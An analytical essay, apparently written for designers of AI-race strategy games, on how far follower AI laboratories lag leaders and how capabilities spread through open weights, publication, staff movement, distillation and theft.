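These experiments leave out much of what happens in a strategy game. The participants in the AI race could not negotiate and had no government or colleagues to answer to. They could not steal, publish, attack or stop altogether. An accident harmed only the player who caused it, whereas a disaster with advanced AI could also harm the company in second place. If the follower could lose everything in the leader's accident, staying just behind would no longer avoid the risk.

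The race also had no diffusion. A follower could close the gap only by playing Unsafe while the leader played Safe. Kassab and Xie's game did have a spillover, but it gave both players an extra point whenever both invested, so it shortened the race without narrowing the gap. People invested more after a round with a spillover, though this may only mean that those who had just invested tended to do so again.

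### A simple experiment on diffusion

None of these experiments varies the rate of diffusion. The simplest experiment to do so would add two rules to Fernández Domingos and Han's race. A random draw would give one player a two-step head start, so that being behind did not depend on how cautiously someone had played. In half of the pairs, chosen at random, the follower would also move forward by a quarter of the remaining gap after every round. Both players would know this rule from the start.

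If both players made the same moves for five rounds, the gap would still be two steps without diffusion but just under half a step with it. From there, a follower playing Unsafe against a Safe leader would need five rounds to overtake without diffusion but only one with it. With diffusion, the follower might therefore play Safe while the gap closed by itself, or might find Unsafe more tempting because a single risky move could win the race.

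First-round choices would give the cleanest comparison, because nobody would yet have a rival's move to copy. A study would need about 370 pairs with diffusion and 370 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between, say, 55 and 65 percent Unsafe play among followers. That is more than four times as many pairs as in the existing experiment. Using every round would probably require fewer people, but copying would affect the results.

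The experiment could also separate the closeness effect from the prize effect by offering half of the pairs in each group a prize of 100 units and the other half 33. The smaller prize would represent a lead that lasts a third as long. Suppose diffusion made players more reckless when the prize was 100 units, but players with diffusion and a 33-unit prize were no more reckless than players with no diffusion and a 100-unit prize. Then a game that closed the gap without reducing the prize would exaggerate the pressure to race.

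## How far behind followers are in practice

The players in those experiments could see exactly how many steps separated them. Researchers can't count the steps between real laboratories, so they compare dates. They take the follower's best model and measure how long ago the leader first had one as good. This gives the calendar lag rather than the catch-up time.

### Working out one lag

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured its lag behind closed models with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The first closed model to reach that score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, was released 64 days earlier, on 1 September.

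By 3 December the open model was 93 days behind, although it had not changed. Each day without a better open model adds a day to the lag, and the next release reduces it. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each one is three months behind the leader at release. The follower's lag rises from three months to seven between releases and averages five. A headline on release day would report a three-month lag, but a game that updates its scores at regular intervals should use a figure closer to five.

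The lag also doesn't measure how many points ahead the leader is. On 3 December the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, whose score of 368 was 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro's. If Fable 5.2 had scored 500, the lag would still have been 93 days.

The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot made the earlier Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Raschka uses the date the weights become public, which gives Kimi K3 a lag of 95 days. Using 16 July instead would shorten the lag by up to 11 days.

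### Open models and closed models

Epoch AI averages the lag over a period instead of measuring it on release days. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far on its Capabilities Index, then found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

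"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every score. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5 percent of the resamples, it counts as having caught up. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release and just over six months behind by 28 May, but under the 5 percent rule it can still count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro.

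When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, open models' average lag rose from four months to six. On average, then, the follower has plausibly matched the model the leader had four months ago and probably matched the one it had six months ago.

METR, a research organisation, scores models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026 and estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also estimated that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. But Epoch AI found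 that the average lag grew slightly, so Mozilla's growth rates look less reliable than its estimate of the lag.

Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Its estimate of the lag is close to Epoch AI's, but it assumes the user runs the open model on a large cluster. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips. In a game, a small team that downloads the best open model may therefore be unable to run it.

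The lag can be longer on individual skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a lag of about seven months on a test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Several organisations have measured cyberattack skills, which matter more for strategy games.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. The four-month figure in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as two American models released four months earlier.

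The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to link many steps into a complete attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then, so DeepSeek's lag on this network was longer than AISI's headline range.

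AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were all from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and followers might take longer to match them.

The first evidence is mixed. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete software exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months before they wrote. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3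 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. These findings are compatible, because two models can both build complete exploits while one does so much more often.

### China and the United States

The open-closed gap is different from the China-US gap, though people often treat them as the same because the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. In Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading American developer of open models was about three months behind the leading Chinese one. Game designers should therefore not assume that an American open-model company is ahead of every Chinese team.

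The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the two countries directly. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

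P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI fitted this equation to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted each model's estimated ability to a points scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly 13 times the odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek's own results put the same model level with American models that were only two months old. The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public. In one of these, PortBench, models translate software from one programming language into another. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On each of three mathematics tests, the two models scored within three percentage points of each other.

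Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed as well overall as GPT-5.2, a model from six months earlier. The two estimates cover different Chinese companies, use partly different tests and have margins of error, so they don't show that China gained two months between May and July.

Press coverage often describes the gap as nearly closed. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI for the view that China appears to be erasing the American lead this year. The same article reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July and ninth by September. It dropped because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. A model's rank falls several places when a few rivals release at about the same time,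 so it is a poor guide to how many months a country is behind.

### One model with six different lags

GLM-5.2's lag, like Kimi K3's, depends on the test. Several groups, including AISI and CAISI, measured the lag around the model's release on 16 June 2026. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) also calculated it on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 was about level with | Lag at release |
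|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, complete network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

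AISI and CAISI agree on cyber despite using different tasks, which is reassuring. Overall, though, the lag is shortest on tests the developer chose and longest on long tasks where mistakes can build up. Games about automated AI research or large cyberattacks mostly involve long tasks, so a designer has reason to prefer the lower half of the table.

### Why some gaps close by themselves

Many tests have a maximum score of 100 percent, so the gap between two models can shrink as both approach it. Suppose the follower's odds of solving a task are always a third of the leader's. When the leader solves 50 percent of the tasks, the follower solves 25 percent. When the leader solves 90 percent, the follower solves 75 percent, and when the leader solves 99 percent, the follower solves 97 percent. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 2, even though the follower's odds are still a third of the leader's.

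In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out when the gap between a leader's and a follower's scores must close. They compare a frontier developer, whose training spending grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms increase the effective compute of both, but the frontier developer's grows faster. If a measure has an upper limit, the difference between their scores always goes to zero in the long run. If it has no limit, the difference disappears only if the score rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given fairly smooth growth). On other measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can handle, the difference persists and may grow.

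The same ability can often be measured either way. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Once models are right nearly every time, this engineer gains little from a better one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, so a better model is always worth having. In a game, a follower could soon match the leader at writing convincing phishing emails and still be far behind at running a month-long research programme.

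A ceiling affects the calendar lag less directly. The lag depends only on which model scored higher and when, so squeezing the top of the scale wouldn't change it if the scores were exact. Because they aren't, a couple of lucky answers near a ceiling can take months off the measured lag. For example, one of CAISI's mathematics tests has 58 problems, each worth 1.7 percentage points. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent on it, while the much stronger Mythos Preview scored 95.0 percent, so the follower would have no lag at all on that test.

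Followers can also narrow a gap by choosing what to work on. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers as dividing their investment among skills such as coding and mathematics to win as many comparisons with rivals as they can. The first improvements in a skill take less investment than later ones, so a developer that is behind in a skill can improve quickly. The paper's data come from LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and from usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged, and the number near the top grew, but each kept some of its own strengths.

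Developers in their model don't copy each other, so gaps close only because progress becomes harder at the top. Anyone who attributed all of that catching up to diffusion would set the diffusion rate in the catch-up rule too high. Chance can add to the error, since a developer with an unluckily low score in one category will probably do better the next time.

Some followers may be improving more on the tests than at the underlying work. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-model developers push harder for high scores on public benchmarks. If so, Epoch's four-month estimate is too short. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the unpublished PortBench also tests a harder and more practical skill than most of the public benchmarks. A fair check would need public and private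 versions of the same test.

### What leaders keep back

The public lag doesn't account for models that the leader has finished but not released. The real lag is the public lag plus the time the leader keeps a finished model to itself, minus the time the follower does. If the public lag is four months, and the leader waits three months before release while the follower waits one, the real lag is six months. Outsiders seldom know either delay, which makes the real lag hard to calculate.

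Mythos Preview offers a rare chance to compare a restricted model with public ones. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations that defend software. CAISI tested it alongside public models on ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview scored 57, so including the restricted model nearly doubles GLM-5.2's gap to the leader.

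A restricted model can also hide who is ahead. In mid-April, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.7, had only just reached the level on Epoch AI's index that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had set 56 days earlier. Based on public models alone, Anthropic appeared to be about two months behind, but it already had Mythos Preview, which beat even the later GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and on most of CAISI's software and science tests. GPT-5.5 did better on CAISI's other main cyber test, so even when both models could be tested, which one led depended on the skill.

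Leaders may withhold more as models become more dangerous. In November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. If leaders withhold more, public measurements will understate the gaps where accurate figures matter most for strategy games.

### How often the lead changes hands

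The leading American labs are much closer to one another than to the best Chinese labs. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead from February 2024 through June 2026, about one every seven weeks.

In the scores behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, the leader changed four times in one period of less than four months. OpenAI led with GPT-5 until 18 November 2025, when Google passed it with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI regained the lead on 11 December with GPT-5.2. Google retook it on 19 February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI passed Google again two weeks later with GPT-5.4 Pro.

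Some of these changes are too small to trust. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, but each model's uncertainty range was about 151 to 161. The count also depends on when companies release their models. Two laboratories with equally capable internal models would appear to overtake each other every few weeks if they took turns releasing them.

Other American laboratories were also close behind. When Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, it scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 62 days earlier. Two months is a reasonable estimate of how far a serious American follower lagged in this period, though like the other figures it measures only the gap between public releases.

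The pattern continued in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS. The company in first place kept changing, but every leader in these examples was American. A game can include both facts by giving American companies lags of a few weeks that can easily reverse and Chinese companies a longer lag that rarely reverses. If turns last six months, the lead might change three or four times in one turn, so naming a single leader for the whole turn gives that player an advantage no real company has kept for long.

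### Could the Chinese lag grow to nine months?

In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Suggested causes include tighter rules on renting advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation. The forecast is conditional, and Ahmed gives no method for the nine-month figure.

The forecast could still provide a natural test of how followers catch up. Chip-rental rules mainly slow a follower's own research, while defences against distillation reduce diffusion. If the lag grew soon after the defences took effect and nothing else had changed, diffusion probably mattered a lot. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) takes that view, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but it is a political document that argues for action against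 Chinese models. Mozilla's report describes the specific allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 as "asserted, and unshown".

The size of any increase also depends on the starting estimate. A lag of nine months would be only about one month longer than CAISI's May estimate, but triple the lag on Raschka's measure. Comparing an old figure from one method with a new figure from another could therefore suggest that the lag had grown sharply, or not at all, without any real change.

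A calendar lag also can't grow by more than one month per month, and it grows that fast only when the follower makes no progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model from 1 September 2026, so on Raschka's measure the best open model's lag can't reach nine months before June 2027. It will reach nine months then only if no open model beats Claude Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

A partial slowdown in diffusion would take longer to show. In the earlier formula, with 80 percent of the follower's progress coming from diffusion, cutting the rate of diffusion by a third eventually stretches a six-month lag to nine months, but after a year the lag would be only about eight. The new defences are therefore unlikely to have a visible effect within a few weeks, and any change seen that early probably has another cause.

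So far, Raschka's release-day figures have fallen instead, from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. This doesn't show that the restrictions have failed, because two releases are too few to establish a trend and Moonshot may have gathered its data and rented its chips before the restrictions took effect.

If the lag does grow, the restrictions may be the cause, but American laboratories may also have sped up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. A follower working as fast as before would take longer to match a larger jump. They also report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, while the amount added each quarter has been growing by a factor of about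 2.5 a year. That imbalance could widen the gap without any new rule.

The way the gap was measured changed during the same period. On 1 September, Kimi K3 was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mozilla's figures. Artificial Analysis then switched to a new set of tests, and Kimi K3 was nine points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The two gaps can't be compared because the difference between them reflects both the new tests and Anthropic's newer model. Release timing could also mislead, because the lag is longest just before the next Chinese release.

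Chip rules aimed at China don't restrict American developers of open models such as Amazon. If Amazon's lag and the Chinese lag both grew by three months, the most likely cause would be faster progress by the leaders. If only the Chinese lag grew, the restrictions would be a better explanation. It would be harder to tell whether the rules on renting chips or the defences against distillation were responsible. A Chinese laboratory that trained mainly on domestic chips would lose little from the rental rules, so if it fell behind as much as the laboratories that relied on rented chips, the defences against distillation would be the more likely cause.

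## How capabilities pass from leader to follower

Tighter rules on chip rental and better defences against distillation widen the gap only if followers were relying on rented chips or distillation. Followers also gain capability from the leader through downloads, papers and new employees. These routes differ in how fast they work, what they transfer and what a follower needs before it can use them. If a game combines them all into one monthly rate, players can't see what closing any single route would achieve.

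### Open-weight release

A follower that downloads an open-weight model can immediately run it, examine it and train it further. To build a successor, it still has to assemble its own training data and run its own experiments. Mozilla's September 2026 report on open models counted 16 notable releases. None came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

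Downloading an open-weight model can save a company the cost of training a base model. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its coding model on a Chinese open-weight model and could therefore offer it for much less than OpenAI and Anthropic charge. Newcomers benefit too. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and is quoted in Willison (2025), describes Chinese laboratories that started building large models only after DeepSeek's success, many of which got roughly level with the best open models in only about six months. They had DeepSeek's papers as well as its weights, so their speed doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed.

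A model's size limits who can use a downloaded copy. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,560 gigabytes. It can run on fewer chips than the 64 in Mozilla's set-up. vLLM, a common program for running models, requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300s for it, though serving many users takes several machines. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, a much smaller open model, needs 180 gigabytes and fits on one chip.

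Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, express this trade-off as a formula. A company adapts somebody else's model, whose openness runs from 0 (unavailable) to 1 (fully open):

cost to the company = improvement² / openness + running-cost rate × final performance × openness

Suppose the company raises a model's performance from 10 to 12 and the running-cost rate is 0.1. With a fully open model, it pays 4 for the adaptation and 1.2 for running, or 5.2 in total. With a half-open model, it pays 8 for the adaptation but only 0.6 for running, because the developer still hosts part of the service, so the total is 8.6. If the running-cost rate is 1 instead, the fully open model costs 16 and the half-open one 14. The units are arbitrary, but under this formula a very large open model can cost a small team more than paid access.

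Developers also tend to close their models as the models improve. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a developer with a strong AI system earns more by charging for access, and a developer with a weak one opens it to attract users. But companies also reconsider their policies for other reasons. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's success as a motive, while Meta campaigned for open models in 2024 and later wavered, according to Epoch AI.

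A one-off transfer is a good way to represent a model release in a game. On the day of release, every player below the model's level rises to it if they have enough chips. Players with fewer chips get a smaller version.

### Whom a withheld release slows

Keeping a laboratory's weights private delays only the groups that can't find an equivalent elsewhere. Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and well-funded competitors, from opportunistic attackers and the many scattered people who defend software. In the model's baseline, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years.

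After a laboratory withholds a model's weights for a year, the adversaries have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute, and the defenders have a 50 percent chance. If the laboratory then publishes the weights, the defenders gain more than the adversaries because more of them still lack an equivalent. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full benefit, since they rarely have another way to get the capability. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them. If they are roughly right, withholding hinders opportunistic attackers much more than it hinders the rival state in a strategy game.

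A laboratory can also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This helps only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Call the defenders' yearly rate of deployment μ, the adversaries' rate of finding a substitute λ, and the length of the window in years τ. The probability that a defender gets there first is:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

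If defenders take three months on average, so that μ is 4, and λ is 0.95 as in the baseline, a three-month window has a 57 percent chance of working and a six-month window has a 74 percent chance. Even an unlimited window has an 81 percent chance, because the adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. A designer can use the formula for restricted releases like that of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Publication

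OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in 2020 but didn't release the weights, so others had to train their own. EleutherAI, a collective of researchers, formed to replicate it. Its GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. The Chinese model PanGu-α also seems to have been an attempt to match GPT-3 that fell short. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, which had as many parameters as GPT-3 and, according to its developers, comparable performance. All three groups could read the paper, but it couldn't give them chips or experience of training at that size, and they differed mainly in how much of these they had.

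After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a few academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, even though little about it was public. Epoch AI uses this case to show that know-how spreads between laboratories, but doubts that this can make up for having a tenth of the compute.

A delay represents publication better than a constant leak does, because a follower needs time to test a published method and train a model with it. Seven months is a reasonable setting for a difficult result with little documentation, and three or four months for a method that many laboratories were already exploring. The designer can shorten the delay for followers with plenty of chips and lengthen it for the rest.

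The leading laboratories now disclose much less about their methods. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, and both OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning from customers. Qiu and colleagues show that stronger models tend to have a larger share of closed components. DeepSeek, by contrast, has published important methods. A game set in 2026 should probably let American leaders learn more from Chinese followers' publications than they did in 2020, and let Chinese followers learn less from American ones.

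### Movement of staff

A paper usually describes the version of a method that worked. Suppose a laboratory tried 20 versions and published only the last. A researcher who worked there can tell a new employer about the other 19, including those that looked promising but wasted a month of computing time. The researcher can also recognise a training run that is going wrong. This knowledge is useful only if the new employer has enough compute to act on it.

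Researchers move in both directions between leaders and followers. Epoch AI mentions people who left OpenAI for Mistral, a French company with much less compute, and others who left poorer laboratories and universities for richer companies. Higher pay generally draws researchers to the leaders. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living.

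SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* reports Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in 2025 alone, so the flow was still at about 55 percent of its 2017 level just before 2025. China is trying to bring Chinese-born researchers home. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that the Trump administration is helping by pushing Chinese AI talent out of the country.

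Fewer arrivals and more returns have different effects in a game. A researcher who returns from an American laboratory brings know-how to China at once, while one who never leaves China strengthens Chinese research without bringing anything from the leader. Fewer arrivals also mean fewer people who could later return with inside knowledge. The 89 percent figure is therefore better evidence about the two countries' own research than about diffusion.

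A laboratory can get far with mostly home-trained researchers, as DeepSeek has. More than half of its AI researchers studied only at Chinese universities, according to Contrary Research's *AI progress the battlefield of cold war 2.0*. The others may still have mattered, since one experienced person can redirect a whole team. The salary and migration figures don't measure how many months a hire saves the follower.

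A game can model routine staff moves between the leader and the follower as a small, steady leak of knowledge in both directions. A sudden departure of senior staff works better as a one-time transfer. That transfer should not lift the follower above the level the leader had reached when those people left, and its value should fade as the leader's methods change.

### Distillation

In distillation, the follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model learns from solutions that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. Answers that include the reasoning usually help more than bare answers, because the weaker model can learn the steps.

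Distillation uses little text by the standards of AI training. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, according to Epoch AI, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The amount of compute distillation saves depends on the test. On MATH, a set of competition problems, models distilled from R1 matched models that had used at least hundreds of times as much compute in pre-training, the first stage of training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they matched models that had used several times as much.

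Narrow tests can exaggerate how much distillation improves a model's general ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Other parts of its training also contributed, so distillation can account for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. A model that has to act in many settings also needs a lot of trial-and-error training of its own, so the follower still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the training.

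The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to estimate how many months Chinese laboratories gain from distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains the estimate. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that alone should put China about 13 months behind. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling is worth 3.25 months, so distillation helps China about as much as quadrupling its compute would. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same fourfold comparison, but it relies on the same estimate and so isn't independent support.

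There is little direct evidence for the 6.5-month figure. Some of it comes from the R1 experiments, in which DeepSeek distilled its own model with full access to the model's reasoning. A lab that works from another company's answers has less to learn from, but it can choose the questions that matter most to it.

### Accusations, denials and defences

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese laboratories, including about 13 million to MiniMax that focused on coding. In September it accused Alibaba of conducting more than 151 million exchanges within three months, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Anthropic can count the exchanges, but it can't observe how much a rival's model improved by training on them. It also competes with the companies it accuses.

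Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations on 8 September (MeriTalk, *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*). Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knows about it. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation.

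The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but DeepSeek couldn't have used GPT-5 to train the original R1.

The agencies also accuse Moonshot of extracting significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. If a large training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI assumes, Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of Kimi K3's training, unless it had early access. So even if the accusation is true, the extracted data may account for little of what Kimi K3 can do.

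Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation produced their advances, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One press report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. Another gave a technical reason, paraphrasing Zhang as arguing that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance pass it.

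A former ByteDance researcher told the newsletter that some laboratories distilled Claude because they were short of chips and good data and wanted to move fast. That account fits the compute estimate better than it fits the agencies' view that distillation is the core of everything. If ByteDance keeps to its ban, its next models will be unusually useful to compare with those of laboratories that distil, although ByteDance also has more money than the start-ups.

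American companies have made distillation harder. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' reasoning and use software that flags suspected attempts. Anthropic reports early evidence of a 90 to 99 percent reduction in the data that distillers collect, though it expects attackers to find new methods. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

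The difference between a 90 and a 99 percent cut in data matters a lot. If a laboratory had been collecting 100 billion tokens, a 90 percent cut would leave 10 billion, two and a half times what it takes to distil R1. A 99 percent cut would leave 1 billion, a quarter of what R1 takes. A broad range of skills probably takes more text than R1's reasoning did, and answers without reasoning teach less, so even a 90 percent cut may hurt. But an umpire shouldn't assume that diffusion falls in proportion to the data.

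A steady leak of capabilities represents distillation well as long as the follower has access to the leader's models. When the leader improves its defences, the umpire slows the leak but leaves the follower's current capability level unchanged.

### Theft

Theft of weights is the route with the least public evidence. ChinaTalk lists spying among the ways followers benefit, but gives no example or estimate of its value. Commey's acquisition rates cover theft, distillation and foreign releases, with no separate figure for theft. Neither source names a confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's weights. Successful thefts often stay secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that theft is rare.

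The theft in *AI 2027* is fictional, as are the theft success rates in every game. If a designer gives a theft card a 30 percent chance of success, no published record can confirm or refute that number. A sensible test is to run the game with two very different rates and see whether the ending changes.

Commey distinguishes between having alternative routes to a capability and needing several things at once. When a follower has two alternative routes that each take 12 months on average, the first to finish takes six months on average, as in the earlier example. But a follower that needs both stolen weights and the chips to run them has to wait for whichever comes last, which takes 18 months on average if each takes 12. A game that counts the follower as successful as soon as the weights arrive can therefore make theft look far quicker than it is.

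A chip shortage would slow distillation, the use of stolen weights and the follower's own experiments at once, though Commey's model treats these routes as independent. An umpire who rolls separately for each route should apply the shortage to all three.

A game can model stolen weights as a one-off transfer and stolen methods as a steady leak. It should also model theft separately from distillation, even though political arguments often call both stealing, because the leader defends against them differently. Distillation requires access to a service that the leader sells, so the leader can restrict that service. Preventing a break-in requires security around the leader's own computers and staff.

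### The savings from coming second

A follower can save money just by learning that the leader's method works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since runners and laboratories alike may try harder once somebody has shown that a goal is possible. ChatGPT had this effect on DeepSeek, giving it a direction for its research before any particular method. A source familiar with the company told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. It had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis.

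Followers also pay less for inputs. For example, according to ChinaTalk, leading laboratories pay a premium for new practice environments, which are sets of tasks that models train on by trial and error. A follower that waits a few months might get the same environments for a tenth of the price and spend the savings on computing.

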